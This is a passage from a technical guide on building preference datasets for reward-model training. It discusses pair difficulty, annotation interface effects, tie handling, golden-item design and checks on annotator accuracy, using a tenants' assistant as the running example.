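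Their explanation is that some distinctions are too fine for a small model. In tests on the smaller dataset, a model with 3 billion parameters did best using 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best using 81%. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help, so they conclude that wrong labels weren't the main cause. But this test doesn't rule out wrong labels, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would have made three quarters wrong.

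### The evidence for close pairs

The argument for close pairs is that a comparison has almost no effect on training when the reward model already scores the preferred answer much higher. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.5 when the two scores are equal, but only 0.02 when the preferred answer scores 4 points higher.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, built a selection method on this. They calculated the gap for every pair in a dataset, using the scores that DPO implies for a model already trained on preferences. Then they trained new models on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table compares this with training on a random 10% and on the full dataset. HH is again Anthropic's data, and SHP is a large set of human preferences.

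| Dataset | Labels | Reward model's accuracy on RewardBench: smallest gaps / random / all | DPO policy's win rate, corrected for length: smallest gaps / random / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Human | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 | 17.9 / 16.6 / 17.8 |
| HH | Human | 70.5 / 68.0 / 71.1 | – |
| Skywork | AI | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 | 20.6 / 19.6 / 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 | 18.4 / 17.5 / 18.4 |
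| RLHFlow | AI | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 | 19.9 / 18.6 / 18.7 |

The selected tenth beat the random tenth every time. It didn't generally beat the full dataset at training reward models, and that comparison is the one that matters to a team that has already paid for its labels. On Skywork, the reward model trained on the selected tenth got 61% of the reasoning questions right, compared with 84% for the full dataset and 63% for the random tenth. Most of the differences between policies are one or two points on AlpacaEval 2, so chance may explain some of them.

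The method also doesn't quite match its rationale. Qi and colleagues argue that the ideal gap is near zero and that negative gaps are undesirable, but they rank pairs by the signed gap, so the most negative come first. If more than a tenth of a dataset has negative gaps, the selected tenth consists of pairs on which the selecting model would have predicted the opposite choice, and it includes close pairs only by accident. This may be why the reward model's accuracy was only 62.8% with 5% of SHP, while it stayed between 69.8% and 71.1% with anything from 10% to the full dataset.

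### Why the experiments disagree

Neither the training method (reward model or DPO) nor the source of the labels (human or AI) explains why some studies favor close pairs and others favor clear ones. For reward models trained on human labels, the Fudan result and that of Qi and colleagues conflict on the same HH data. For DPO with AI labels, Qi and colleagues kept the tenth of UltraFeedback with the smallest gaps, while Gao and colleagues discarded the half with the highest losses. Loss rises as the gap falls, so Gao and colleagues discarded the kind of pairs that Qi and colleagues kept.

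Model size doesn't explain it either. If small models can't handle difficult pairs, Qi and colleagues should have had the most trouble, because their reward models had only 2 billion parameters.

A more likely reason is that the gaps came from different sources. Gao and colleagues and the Fudan researchers used models trained on the same dataset the models were sorting. A pair with a very negative gap therefore contradicted the dataset's general pattern, often because its label was wrong. Qi and colleagues used a selecting model trained on other preferences, so a negative gap may have meant that the dataset contained preferences the model had not learned. This is still a guess. Qi and colleagues got nearly the same results with three different selecting models on Skywork, but all three had learned their preferences elsewhere.

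The tests also differed. The Fudan researchers tested their reward models on other comparisons from HH, which penalizes departures from HH's usual pattern. RewardBench contains other kinds of pairs and doesn't penalize such departures in the same way.

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to a team that hasn't collected its labels yet. All three of these selection methods require knowing which answer the annotator chose, so they can help clean a finished dataset but can't be used to pick which candidates to show people. Before labeling, a reward model can be used to estimate the size of the gap between two answers, but not whether the annotator will prefer the one it scored higher. *Finding the Sweet Spot* and *Nemotron-Cascade* do cover how to build pairs, but the first used a reward model's labels and the second mostly reports what its developers found useful.

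### Llama 2's pairs became closer

The difficulty of human comparisons can change during a project, as it did with Meta's Llama 2. Annotators chose the better answer and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included being unsure). The table shows how often Meta's reward models agreed with the annotator's choice on held-out pairs.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
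|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The low figures for near-ties don't necessarily mean the reward models are poor. Annotators also agreed with one another less on these pairs, and no model can reliably predict a choice that another annotator might have reversed.

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over time, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of pairs with one significantly better answer fell, because improved versions of Llama 2 were generating both candidates and annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. Later batches were larger, and the last four supplied 55% of all comparisons. Much of the dataset therefore consisted of labels that were hard to predict, even for Meta's own reward models.

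Meta considered the reward model's accuracy on clearly different answers the most important for improving the policy. That is plausible early on, when the policy writes many poor answers. Later, most of its answers are good, and the reward model has to rank them against each other. Policy training can also turn a small reward gap into a strong preference, so mistakes on close pairs still matter.

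Strength ratings can also go into training. Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward gap in the loss,

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

with a larger m for a stronger preference, so that the reward model had to put clearly different answers further apart. With margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four ratings, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on significantly better answers but slipped from 54.5% to 54.3% on near-ties. The average rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 give the same four ratings to part of the HH data and also got a small gain, from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set. Meta found that margins made the scores more extreme, which may upset later reinforcement learning. The ratings seem more useful for monitoring a dataset than for training on it, since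 they show whether the pairs are becoming too close.

### A mixture for a first dataset

A team collecting its first dataset should probably make about half of its pairs moderately clear and divide the rest between close and very clear ones. For the tenants' assistant, the mixture could look like this:

| Share | Candidates | Typical split to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Two samples from the starting model | 62 to 38 |
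| 50% | Samples from two related models, checkpoints or temperatures | 86 to 14 |
| 25% | A sound answer and one with a known fault | 95 to 5 |

The team can't know how annotators would split on every pair, but it can estimate the split for each source by having two annotators judge the same pairs in a pilot. If a share p of annotators would choose the better answer, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A split of 86 to 14 therefore produces 76% agreement, and 62 to 38 produces 53%. InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 if all pairs were equally difficult, which they surely weren't.

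In the earlier calculation with 10% of labels reversed, this mixture carries about two thirds of the information the team would get if it could put every pair at the ideal distance, and more than three times as much as a dataset of close pairs alone. The loss is worth accepting because the calculation ignores several things that a reward model needs.

Close pairs train the reward model to give similar scores to similarly good answers, and they resemble the comparisons it will have to score as the policy improves. Very clear pairs train it to give low scores to serious faults that are rare in the starting model's answers but that the policy might produce during training. These faults should vary, and some should appear in long, polished answers, so that the reward model doesn't rely on a superficial pattern. For lockout questions, one such answer could be well written but tell the tenant to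 wait for a letter when she needs emergency help.

The team should also record how it produced each pair and measure accuracy separately for each method. If a trained reward model scores the rejected answer above the preferred one, someone should reread the pair before deleting it or reversing the label. The label may be a careless mistake, or it may be correct because one annotator noticed a wrong deadline that the others didn't check.

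These shares are a judgment, and the right ones may be quite different. None of the experiments collected human labels on both close and clear pairs for the same tasks, then trained a reward model on each set with the same labeling budget. That comparison would also need to include annotators' time, since close pairs may take much longer to judge.

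## How the annotation setting changes the labels

An annotator can read the same two answers under the same instructions and choose differently because she has three minutes per pair instead of six, or sees the answers one at a time. To keep labels comparable from month to month, a team has to hold constant the screen, the response scale, the rule for placing the answers, the time allowed, the reference pages, the pay and the pool of annotators.

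Keeping the annotation setting the same throughout collection keeps the labels comparable, but it also preserves any early mistakes. According to Lambert, the effect of small interface changes is not well studied. Several of the best experiments come from other kinds of labeling, so they show what can go wrong with comparisons but not how often.

### Rating answers or comparing them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate single answers from a small language model on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared pairs of the same answers and could call them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4, and checked 500 pairs.

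| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. In most of the mismatches, though, the pair was rated equal under one method and not the other. The methods gave opposite winners for only 14% of all pairs.

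Ordinary disagreement between people could explain most of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, and the agreement was 62.7%, with half a point for pairs that only one side called equal. Ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time when scored the same way. On this rough calculation, switching between ratings and comparisons changed the labels about as much as switching annotators did.

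The feedback method may still affect how good a policy looks. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the ratings-trained one raised it to 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.0 with the ratings-trained one. The researchers conclude that policies look better when evaluated with the method used to train them. The 0.7-point advantage for ratings could easily be chance, but a team that changes methods between two evaluations could mistake the effect of the change for progress.

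### Scales with and without ties

Lambert gives two examples of comparison scales. One has five points with a tie in the middle. The other, which Anthropic used, has eight points and no middle, so annotators have to favor one answer. Without a tie option, choices between equally good answers add noise to the labels, but a tie option lets annotators avoid a difficult decision by calling the answers equal.

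It also matters what the team does with the ties. Suppose that 45 of 100 annotators prefer answer A, 25 prefer B and 30 find them equal. If the team discards the ties, as Bansal and colleagues did for training, A wins 64% of the remaining votes, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.59. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, A gets 60%, and the gap is 0.41. For a tie on a pair with reward gap g, the loss is then

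−½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g),

which is lowest when g is zero.

If the 30 undecided annotators had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the gap would also have been 0.41. A team that adds a tie button midway and discards the ties would therefore make answers look further apart, even though nobody's opinion has changed. "Can't tell" should be separate from the tie button, because an annotator who doesn't understand the law on deposits hasn't judged two answers about it to be equally good.

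### Where an answer appears and what came before it

Suppose annotators slightly favour whichever answer they read first, as if its reward were 0.4 higher. If answers from a new model always come first, they will win 60% of the pairs in which both answers are equally good, and the reward model will learn to score the new model's style higher. If the software orders the answers at random, the new model's share of those wins falls to 50%. The team should still record the positions so that it can check for bias. In 10,000 randomly ordered comparisons without ties, the first answer should win about half the time, and even 52% would be a clear sign of bias.

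Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice flipped. This works less well with people, who may remember the pair. As an additional precaution, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a study of preferences about self-driving cars, avoided arrows and words like "first" and "left" in its questions.

Response speed can also affect judgments. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. If the interface shows answers as the models generate them, the labels may therefore reflect speed. Showing both answers at once, when both are complete, solves this problem.

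Earlier tasks can also influence how annotators label later ones. Annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored how subjective texts were, and one noticed giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Comparisons should suffer less from this, because an annotator who has become stricter will be stricter with both answers. But tiredness doesn't cancel out this way, since a tired annotator may read less of each answer.

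### An experiment with five screen layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues studied labels for hate speech and offensive language, not preferences. They randomly assigned each of 917 annotators in the United States to one of five layouts. Every layout used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions.

| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
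| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The share of items labeled as hate speech was a quarter higher in the fourth layout than in the first. In the last two layouts, annotators used each label more often in the first pass than in the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass. They also suspect that most projects use the single screen, because it takes the fewest clicks.

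The models trained on these labels differed less. On test labels from all five layouts, their balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, ranged from 68% to 70% for hate speech and from 77% to 80% for offensive language. Models also did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others.

The majority labels for individual tweets often differed between layouts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. However, each layout had its own annotators, so some of the difference would have appeared even with identical screens, and the experiment didn't include a second run of the same layout to show how much.

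A team that asks separately about helpfulness and truthfulness faces the same decision about layout. This experiment doesn't show how much the layout would change comparisons, but choosing one layout and keeping it takes little effort.

### Should the person who wrote the task judge the answers?

Lambert raises this question and credits it to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The prompt's writer is the least likely person to misunderstand the task, but she may prefer an answer that agrees with her. If she writes, "My landlord can't raise the rent without my signature, can he?", she may choose an answer that confirms her belief over one that politely corrects it.

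Anthropic's HH-RLHF workers both wrote the messages and chose between the answers. Lambert points out that splitting these jobs between people isn't really practical for conversations, because the next message depends on the chosen answer and has to follow in real time. The jobs are easy to split for single questions. A team that can't split them could have a second person judge a sample of the same pairs, then check whether the writers chose answers that matched the writers' own views more often than the second judges did.

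### Does training reveal preferences or reshape them?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people make comparisons without changing what they value. In their experiments, participants first learned what a delivery vehicle gains and loses in a simple grid world, then chose which of two short paths they preferred.

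Two people with the same values can choose differently between the same two paths. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. It starts five moves from the goal. On path A it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends up six moves from the goal. On path B it makes three moves straight towards the goal. The score so far is −1 on A and −3 on B, so someone who only adds up the points so far prefers A. But the vehicle can finish with 43 points from A and 45 from B, so someone looking for the better decision prefers B.

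The first person judges by partial return and the second by regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible play. Under the usual logistic formula, one rule predicts an 88–12 split for A and the other predicts the same split for B. A reward model trained under the wrong rule could learn the wrong values even from careful choices.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did choices fit the intended rule significantly better? |
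|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes, for both rules |
| Taught people to use one rule | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Taught a rule, then tested it in a different grid world | 10 | Only for partial return |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Only for partial return |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. In a later experiment, where chance affected where the vehicle went, they designed a new question to encourage a third rule, but it significantly moved people towards regret. Small changes in wording can therefore have unintended effects.

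Labels that fit the assumed rule better also didn't guarantee a better reward model. People trained to choose by partial return followed that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices did comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns.

These results apply to text only in a general way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training concerns single responses, where the difference between such rules largely disappears. They had also taught people what to value, so they knew which preferences the labels should reveal. Nobody knows this when people compare, for example, a sympathetic and a brisk answer to a worried tenant.

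Annotators may not have a settled preference before they are asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of research showing that people often form an opinion only when someone asks for it. They accept that choices between clearly better and worse answers are probably stable, and worry mainly about questions of value. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure.

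Two proposed checks are to show annotators some items again in later sessions and to ask them equivalent questions in different words. These would expose unstable answers, but not every misunderstanding. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass both.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an added step intended to draw on annotators' lived experience. The step raised average harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12, with 60 people in one group and 44 in the other, and the ratings of individual items became more varied. It is hard to tell whether the step helped people recognise harms they would have missed or prompted them to look for harm.

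Annotator training is largely meant to reshape annotators' judgments when the specification is prescriptive. When it is descriptive, the team should teach annotators how to use the interface without trying to change their judgments.

### What data workers say about time and metrics

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by AWU-CWA and TechEquity in September 2025, describes the conditions of data workers in the United States. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. The researchers surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. They found participants through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented. The answers are self-reported and also cover jobs such as content moderation and rating search results.

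Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of this group said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. One worker described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. The metrics workers had to meet to remain in good standing were somewhat unclear to 50% and very unclear to 36%.

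The survey can't show how many labels change under these conditions, but time limits can affect which tasks get labeled as well as how carefully people judge them. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. If these are mostly long tasks, a dataset will contain fewer of them than the team planned. Unclear metrics could also lead workers to guess what a checker wants instead of following the specification.

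A change in the instructions to raters can also alter who labels specialised tasks, even if no one joins or leaves the workforce. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

### What response times can add

People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times could show which pairs of answers should have a large reward gap. But the times are only comparable under similar conditions. Suppose one annotator takes 30 seconds over clear pairs and 50 over close ones, while another takes 70 and 110. If the team pooled their times, the second annotator's clear choices would look less certain than the first's close ones. Pooling times across answers of different lengths or across different time limits causes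 the same problem.

*ResponseRank* therefore ranks comparisons by time only within groups, for example those from one annotator. Say an annotator makes one choice quickly and another slowly. Let s₁ and s₂ be the reward gaps in favour of the answers she chose. The method trains the reward model to increase

P = [e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero and pushes both gaps to be positive. If the quick choice has a gap of 1.7 and the slow one a gap of 0.5, P is 42%. If the gaps are swapped, P falls to 17%, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss stays the same. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a team can still use labels with no recorded time.

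In tests on artificial data, ResponseRank matched the performance of a standard reward model using 61% to 83% of the comparisons. The response times were simulated, however, and real annotators get interrupted, which can make their response times longer. The experiment with language models used agreement between annotators instead of response time.

This is promising enough to justify recording the annotator, the start and end times and the stated strength of preference, since a team can't recover these details later. Strength ratings need the same caution as times, because one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

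### Changing the setting midway

A team can use its early batches to improve the setting and then freeze it. If it discovers a serious problem later, it should make the change but measure the effect. Suppose the team with the tenants' assistant wants to raise the time limit from three minutes to six and display the official page next to the answers. It can run an overlap test:

1. Draw 600 pairs at random from those it has already labeled.
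2. Collect four new labels for each pair from different annotators in the current pool, two in the old setting and two in the new one. Assign annotators to the settings at random.
3. Compare agreement within each setting with agreement between them.

Fresh labels in the old setting are necessary because the annotators or their habits may have changed since the team collected the original ones. The results could look like this:

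| Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Old setting with old setting | 74% |
| New setting with new setting | 78% |
| Old setting with new setting | 72% |

Annotators disagree on 26% of pairs even when nothing changes, so the new setting does not explain all the disagreement in the last row. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), a study of four language tasks, annotators were inconsistent even with their own earlier answers.

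The three agreement rates are enough to estimate the shift. For each pair, let p be the share of annotators who would choose the first answer in the old setting and q the share in the new one. Then

(old–old agreement + new–new agreement) / 2 − old–new agreement = average of (p − q)².

Here the result is 0.76 − 0.72 = 0.04. Its square root is 0.20, so the share choosing a given answer typically moved by about 20 percentage points. With 600 pairs, the margin of error on the 0.04 is roughly 0.025, so the typical shift could be from about 12 to 25 points.

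The team then looks for the pairs responsible for the difference. Suppose 180 of the 600 contain a deadline or sum that annotators can check. On these, the more cautious answer wins 45% of the time in the old setting and 75% in the new one, while the other pairs show no clear pattern. The test can't show which setting is better, so the team should read some of the pairs whose labels changed. If the official page confirms the new choices, the team can relabel the old pairs that contain a checkable deadline or sum and keep the rest.

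Each label needs a field for the version of the setting (the time limit, scale, pay and annotator pool) as well as one for the version of the rules. Testing a change in the setting takes 2,400 labels, although the 1,200 from the new setting can go into the training data. If several changes are due, introducing them together and testing them once takes fewer labels than testing each separately. The team can then tell whether its old labels are still usable, but not which change caused a shift.

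## Golden sets and other checks on annotators

Some annotators will misread the instructions, rush or guess. Many teams look for them with golden items, which are pairs of answers where trusted judges have already agreed which is better. An annotator who chooses the other answer has made a mistake if the pair has a right answer, but if the choice is a matter of taste, the team is only penalising people for having different tastes. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

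### Building a golden set

For the tenants' assistant, the team could proceed like this:

1. Draw 300 pairs from the same tasks and candidates that annotators will see.
2. Have three people who know the specification judge each pair alone and note which rule decides it.
3. Discuss the pairs on which they differ. Keep a pair if somebody had overlooked something, such as a wrong deadline, and drop it if they still differ.
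4. Balance the remaining items so that no shortcut earns a pass. The longer answer, the more cautious one and the one on the left should each win about half the time.
5. Mix the items into the ordinary work at random, about one in ten, with the same layout and the same kind of file name.
6. Score every annotator, and also every item. If most of the good annotators fail the same item, its agreed answer is probably wrong or the rule unclear.
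7. Retire items that many annotators have seen, add new ones from newer candidates, and recheck all the answers whenever the specification changes.

According to a checklist in *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021), researchers should report three of these choices: how they selected the golden items, how often the items appeared, and what score an annotator needed.

Figures from OpenAI's summarisation project show why a golden set should use three judges rather than one. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from one of their models, two researchers chose the same summary only 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and the errors independent, each researcher would be right about 84% of the time. About 16% of the answers in a golden set based on one researcher's choices would therefore be wrong, and an annotator who is right 85% of the time would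 match it on only 74% of items. Three researchers would all agree on about 60% of pairs, and fewer than 1% of those answers would be wrong.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements for golden items in preference data. The items should look like ordinary ones, and nearly everyone who pays attention should choose the same answer. The second requirement follows from a simple model in which an annotator pays attention to a share θ of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. If a share p of attentive people would choose answer A, she chooses it with probability

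θp + (1 − θ)/2.

If attentive people split 60 to 40 on a pair, an annotator who always pays attention chooses the more popular option 60% of the time, and one who pays attention half the time and otherwise guesses chooses it 55% of the time. Telling the two apart, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take more than 1,000 such pairs. If attentive people split 95 to 5, the rates are 95% and 72.5%, and about 24 pairs are enough. In experiments on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, Liu and colleagues found that pairs on which attentive people largely agree revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people which option to pick.

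However, items this obvious measure effort more than judgment. An annotator could spot every rude or off-topic answer without ever looking up a deadline. The tenants' team therefore also needs golden items that require checking a fact, and it should score them separately.

### How many golden items a test needs

Short tests often give the wrong result. The table shows how often different annotators would pass a 10-item test with a pass mark of 8 and a 30-item test with a pass mark of 22.

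| Annotator | Passes with 10 items | Passes with 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Is right 70% of the time | 38% | 43% |
| Is right 85% of the time | 82% | 97.2% |

The short test rejects 18% of good annotators, while the long one rejects only 2.8%. But if one task in ten is a golden item, the long test takes 300 tasks, so a guesser can add 270 worthless labels before finishing it. The team can stop the test at the ninth mistake, when the annotator can no longer pass. A guesser makes that mistake after an average of 18 golden items, or 180 tasks. The team should then delete all the guesser's labels.

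Neither test is much use for judging an annotator who is right 70% of the time. Distinguishing her from someone who is right 80% of the time takes about 200 golden items, again with a 5% risk of error either way. Most annotators will never see that many, so a golden set is more useful for finding people who don't try than for ranking the rest.

All these figures hold only if the golden answers are right. If the answers came from a single researcher with the error rate above, almost 40% of the good annotators would fail the long test, instead of 2.8%.

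*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of golden items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 100 pairs would get 10 golden items, and someone who labels 900 would get 30, or one in thirty. The tenants' team could therefore start with one in ten and reduce the share for annotators who stay.

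A team can also pay a bonus to annotators who pass a test on golden items. Liu and colleagues analyse such a contract and find that adding golden items brings the team closer to the ideal result only slowly, because annotators can adjust their effort to the test. The gap from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n golden items, so going from 30 items to 120 slightly more than halves it.

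### Screening, training and monitoring

A team can use golden items to choose annotators, teach them and check their later work, but it needs a separate pool for each use. An item used for teaching can't also be a test, because once an annotator has read why the researchers preferred an answer, her choice on that pair shows only that she remembers the explanation.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants on four criteria. The first two were how often an applicant agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and about how to rank several outputs. The third was the quality of the applicant's written answers to sensitive requests, graded from 1 to 7. The fourth was the applicant's own report of the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers loosely applied cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the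 written answers.

The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, hired without screening to test whether the results would hold for other people, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening probably didn't lower agreement. The second group may have judged easier pairs, and the screening was meant to find people who notice harm and are sensitive to the preferences of different groups, who won't necessarily agree more often. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the agreement rate as a measure of how good the annotators are.

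Stiennon and colleagues monitored annotators throughout their project. Most pairs went to a single annotator, but 10% to 20% of each person's work came from a shared pool, so the researchers could calculate agreement and show annotators where they had differed. Most batches also included pairs with one human-written summary and one from the imitation-trained model. If annotators had started choosing the human summaries more or less often, their standards would probably have shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check works without knowing which summary in a pair is better, though it would miss a change in standards that affected both kinds of summary equally.

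On summaries from the imitation-trained model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that annotators matched researchers better than researchers matched each other. Across the project, annotators' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. Researchers' agreement with each other ranged from 65% to 80% depending on the pairs. A rate of 65% may therefore reflect either hard pairs or a weak annotator, so a fair ranking has to compare annotators on the same pairs.

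Removing the labels of annotators with lower agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. Labels that annotators had marked as less certain were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. This is what one would expect from people who are merely less accurate, since a label that is right 65% of the time still carries about a sixth as much information as one that is right 85% of the time. The researchers had already dismissed the lowest performers, so the finding doesn't extend to people who guess. It makes sense to set the pass mark low enough to keep weak annotators and high enough to remove guessers.

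NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects were stricter. Wang and colleagues report that annotators for the first dataset had to pass a training course and trial assignments. For HelpSteer2, three people rated every answer, and two more rated it if the three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The vendor had people review each annotation at least twice and discarded the work of annotators whom it didn't trust or who regularly disagreed with others.

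### Agreement that comes from filtering

Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2 with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. Like the kappa described earlier, it corrects for chance, but it counts a difference of four points sixteen times as heavily as a difference of one. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after improvements during collection and reached 0.791 in the final dataset.

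Part of the increase was real progress. For example, the team clarified how to judge helpfulness when the request is unclear. But they also kept only the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most on each answer, then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings differed too much. In all, they and the vendor excluded about half of the annotations.

Selection of this sort can produce agreement out of nothing. Suppose five people choose between two answers by flipping coins. At least three of them will always make the same choice, so if the team keeps the three that agree most, agreement rises from 50% to 100%. HelpSteer's scales have more points, which makes the effect weaker, but the later HelpSteer3-Preference dataset reached its kappa of 0.890 with the same kind of filtering. (Omni-Reward's discarded pairs raise a similar doubt.)

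Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Diverging Preferences* how much disagreement the filtering can hide. With NVIDIA's help, they obtained the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including those for samples left out of the published dataset. They subtracted one answer's helpfulness score from the other's to get each annotator's preference and found a kappa of 0.389. Agreement on preferences isn't quite comparable to agreement on single scores, but a team that publishes agreement rates should give the figure before filtering as well as after.

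### Estimating accuracy without golden answers

If one item in ten is golden, a team that pays for 30,000 labels spends 3,000 of them on answers it already knows. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) objects to this cost and proposes arranging workers in layers under a supervisor instead. The scheme is meant for tasks with objective answers that another worker can check.

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Several people have to label the same items. Applied to comparisons, it works like this:

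1. Take the majority choice on each pair as a provisional right answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy a from how often she matches it.
3. Recalculate the right answers, giving each vote a weight of log[a / (1 − a)].
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

This can work because accurate people agree with one another more often than inaccurate people do. If three annotators make independent errors, doubling the agreement rate of any two and subtracting 1 gives (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. If Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Carl on 62%, and Ben and Carl on 59%, only one set of accuracies above 50% fits: 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 65% for Carl. When Ben and Carl both disagree with Ana, the method chooses Ana's answer, because her vote has a weight of 2.2 and theirs total 2.0.

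The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible right answer, so it can also detect an annotator who favours the answer on the left. But it assumes that there is a right answer and that annotators err independently. If Ben and Carl share a shortcut, such as choosing copied sentences, the method will underrate Ana. Golden answers from outside the group avoid this problem.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, used a simpler check, comparing each worker's labels with the majority's. Agreement in its first two batches of 1,000 posts was 0.746 and 0.710, below the 0.80 or so that the researchers had expected. They read some of the labels and found that several prolific workers were answering at random or using the same strategy throughout, although all had approval ratings of at least 98%. These ratings don't mean much because many employers hesitate to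 reject bad work, knowing that workers might retaliate in reviews. The researchers discarded the labels of anyone who matched the majority less than 25% of the time and had the posts labeled again. Later, they admitted only workers with at least 20 labels and a match rate of 50% or more.

These thresholds would be too low for comparisons. With two answers, a guesser matches the majority of the other annotators about half the time, so a cutoff of 25% would catch only people who regularly choose the worse answer.

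### When annotators recognise the golden items

A golden item works as a test only if annotators can't recognize it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a system that finds golden items by pooling what a group of workers have seen. A browser plug-in sends information about each worker's tasks to a shared server. The attack relies on the golden set being small, which makes its items repeat.

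In a preference dataset with one label per ordinary pair, annotators could easily identify golden items by comparing notes, because any pair that two of them had seen must be golden. Suppose the tenants' team has 100 golden items and each annotator sees 30 of them. Ten annotators who compared notes could identify about 85 of the 100. The team can make this harder by also sending a tenth or more of the ordinary pairs to several people, as Stiennon's team did, so that a repeated pair isn't necessarily golden.

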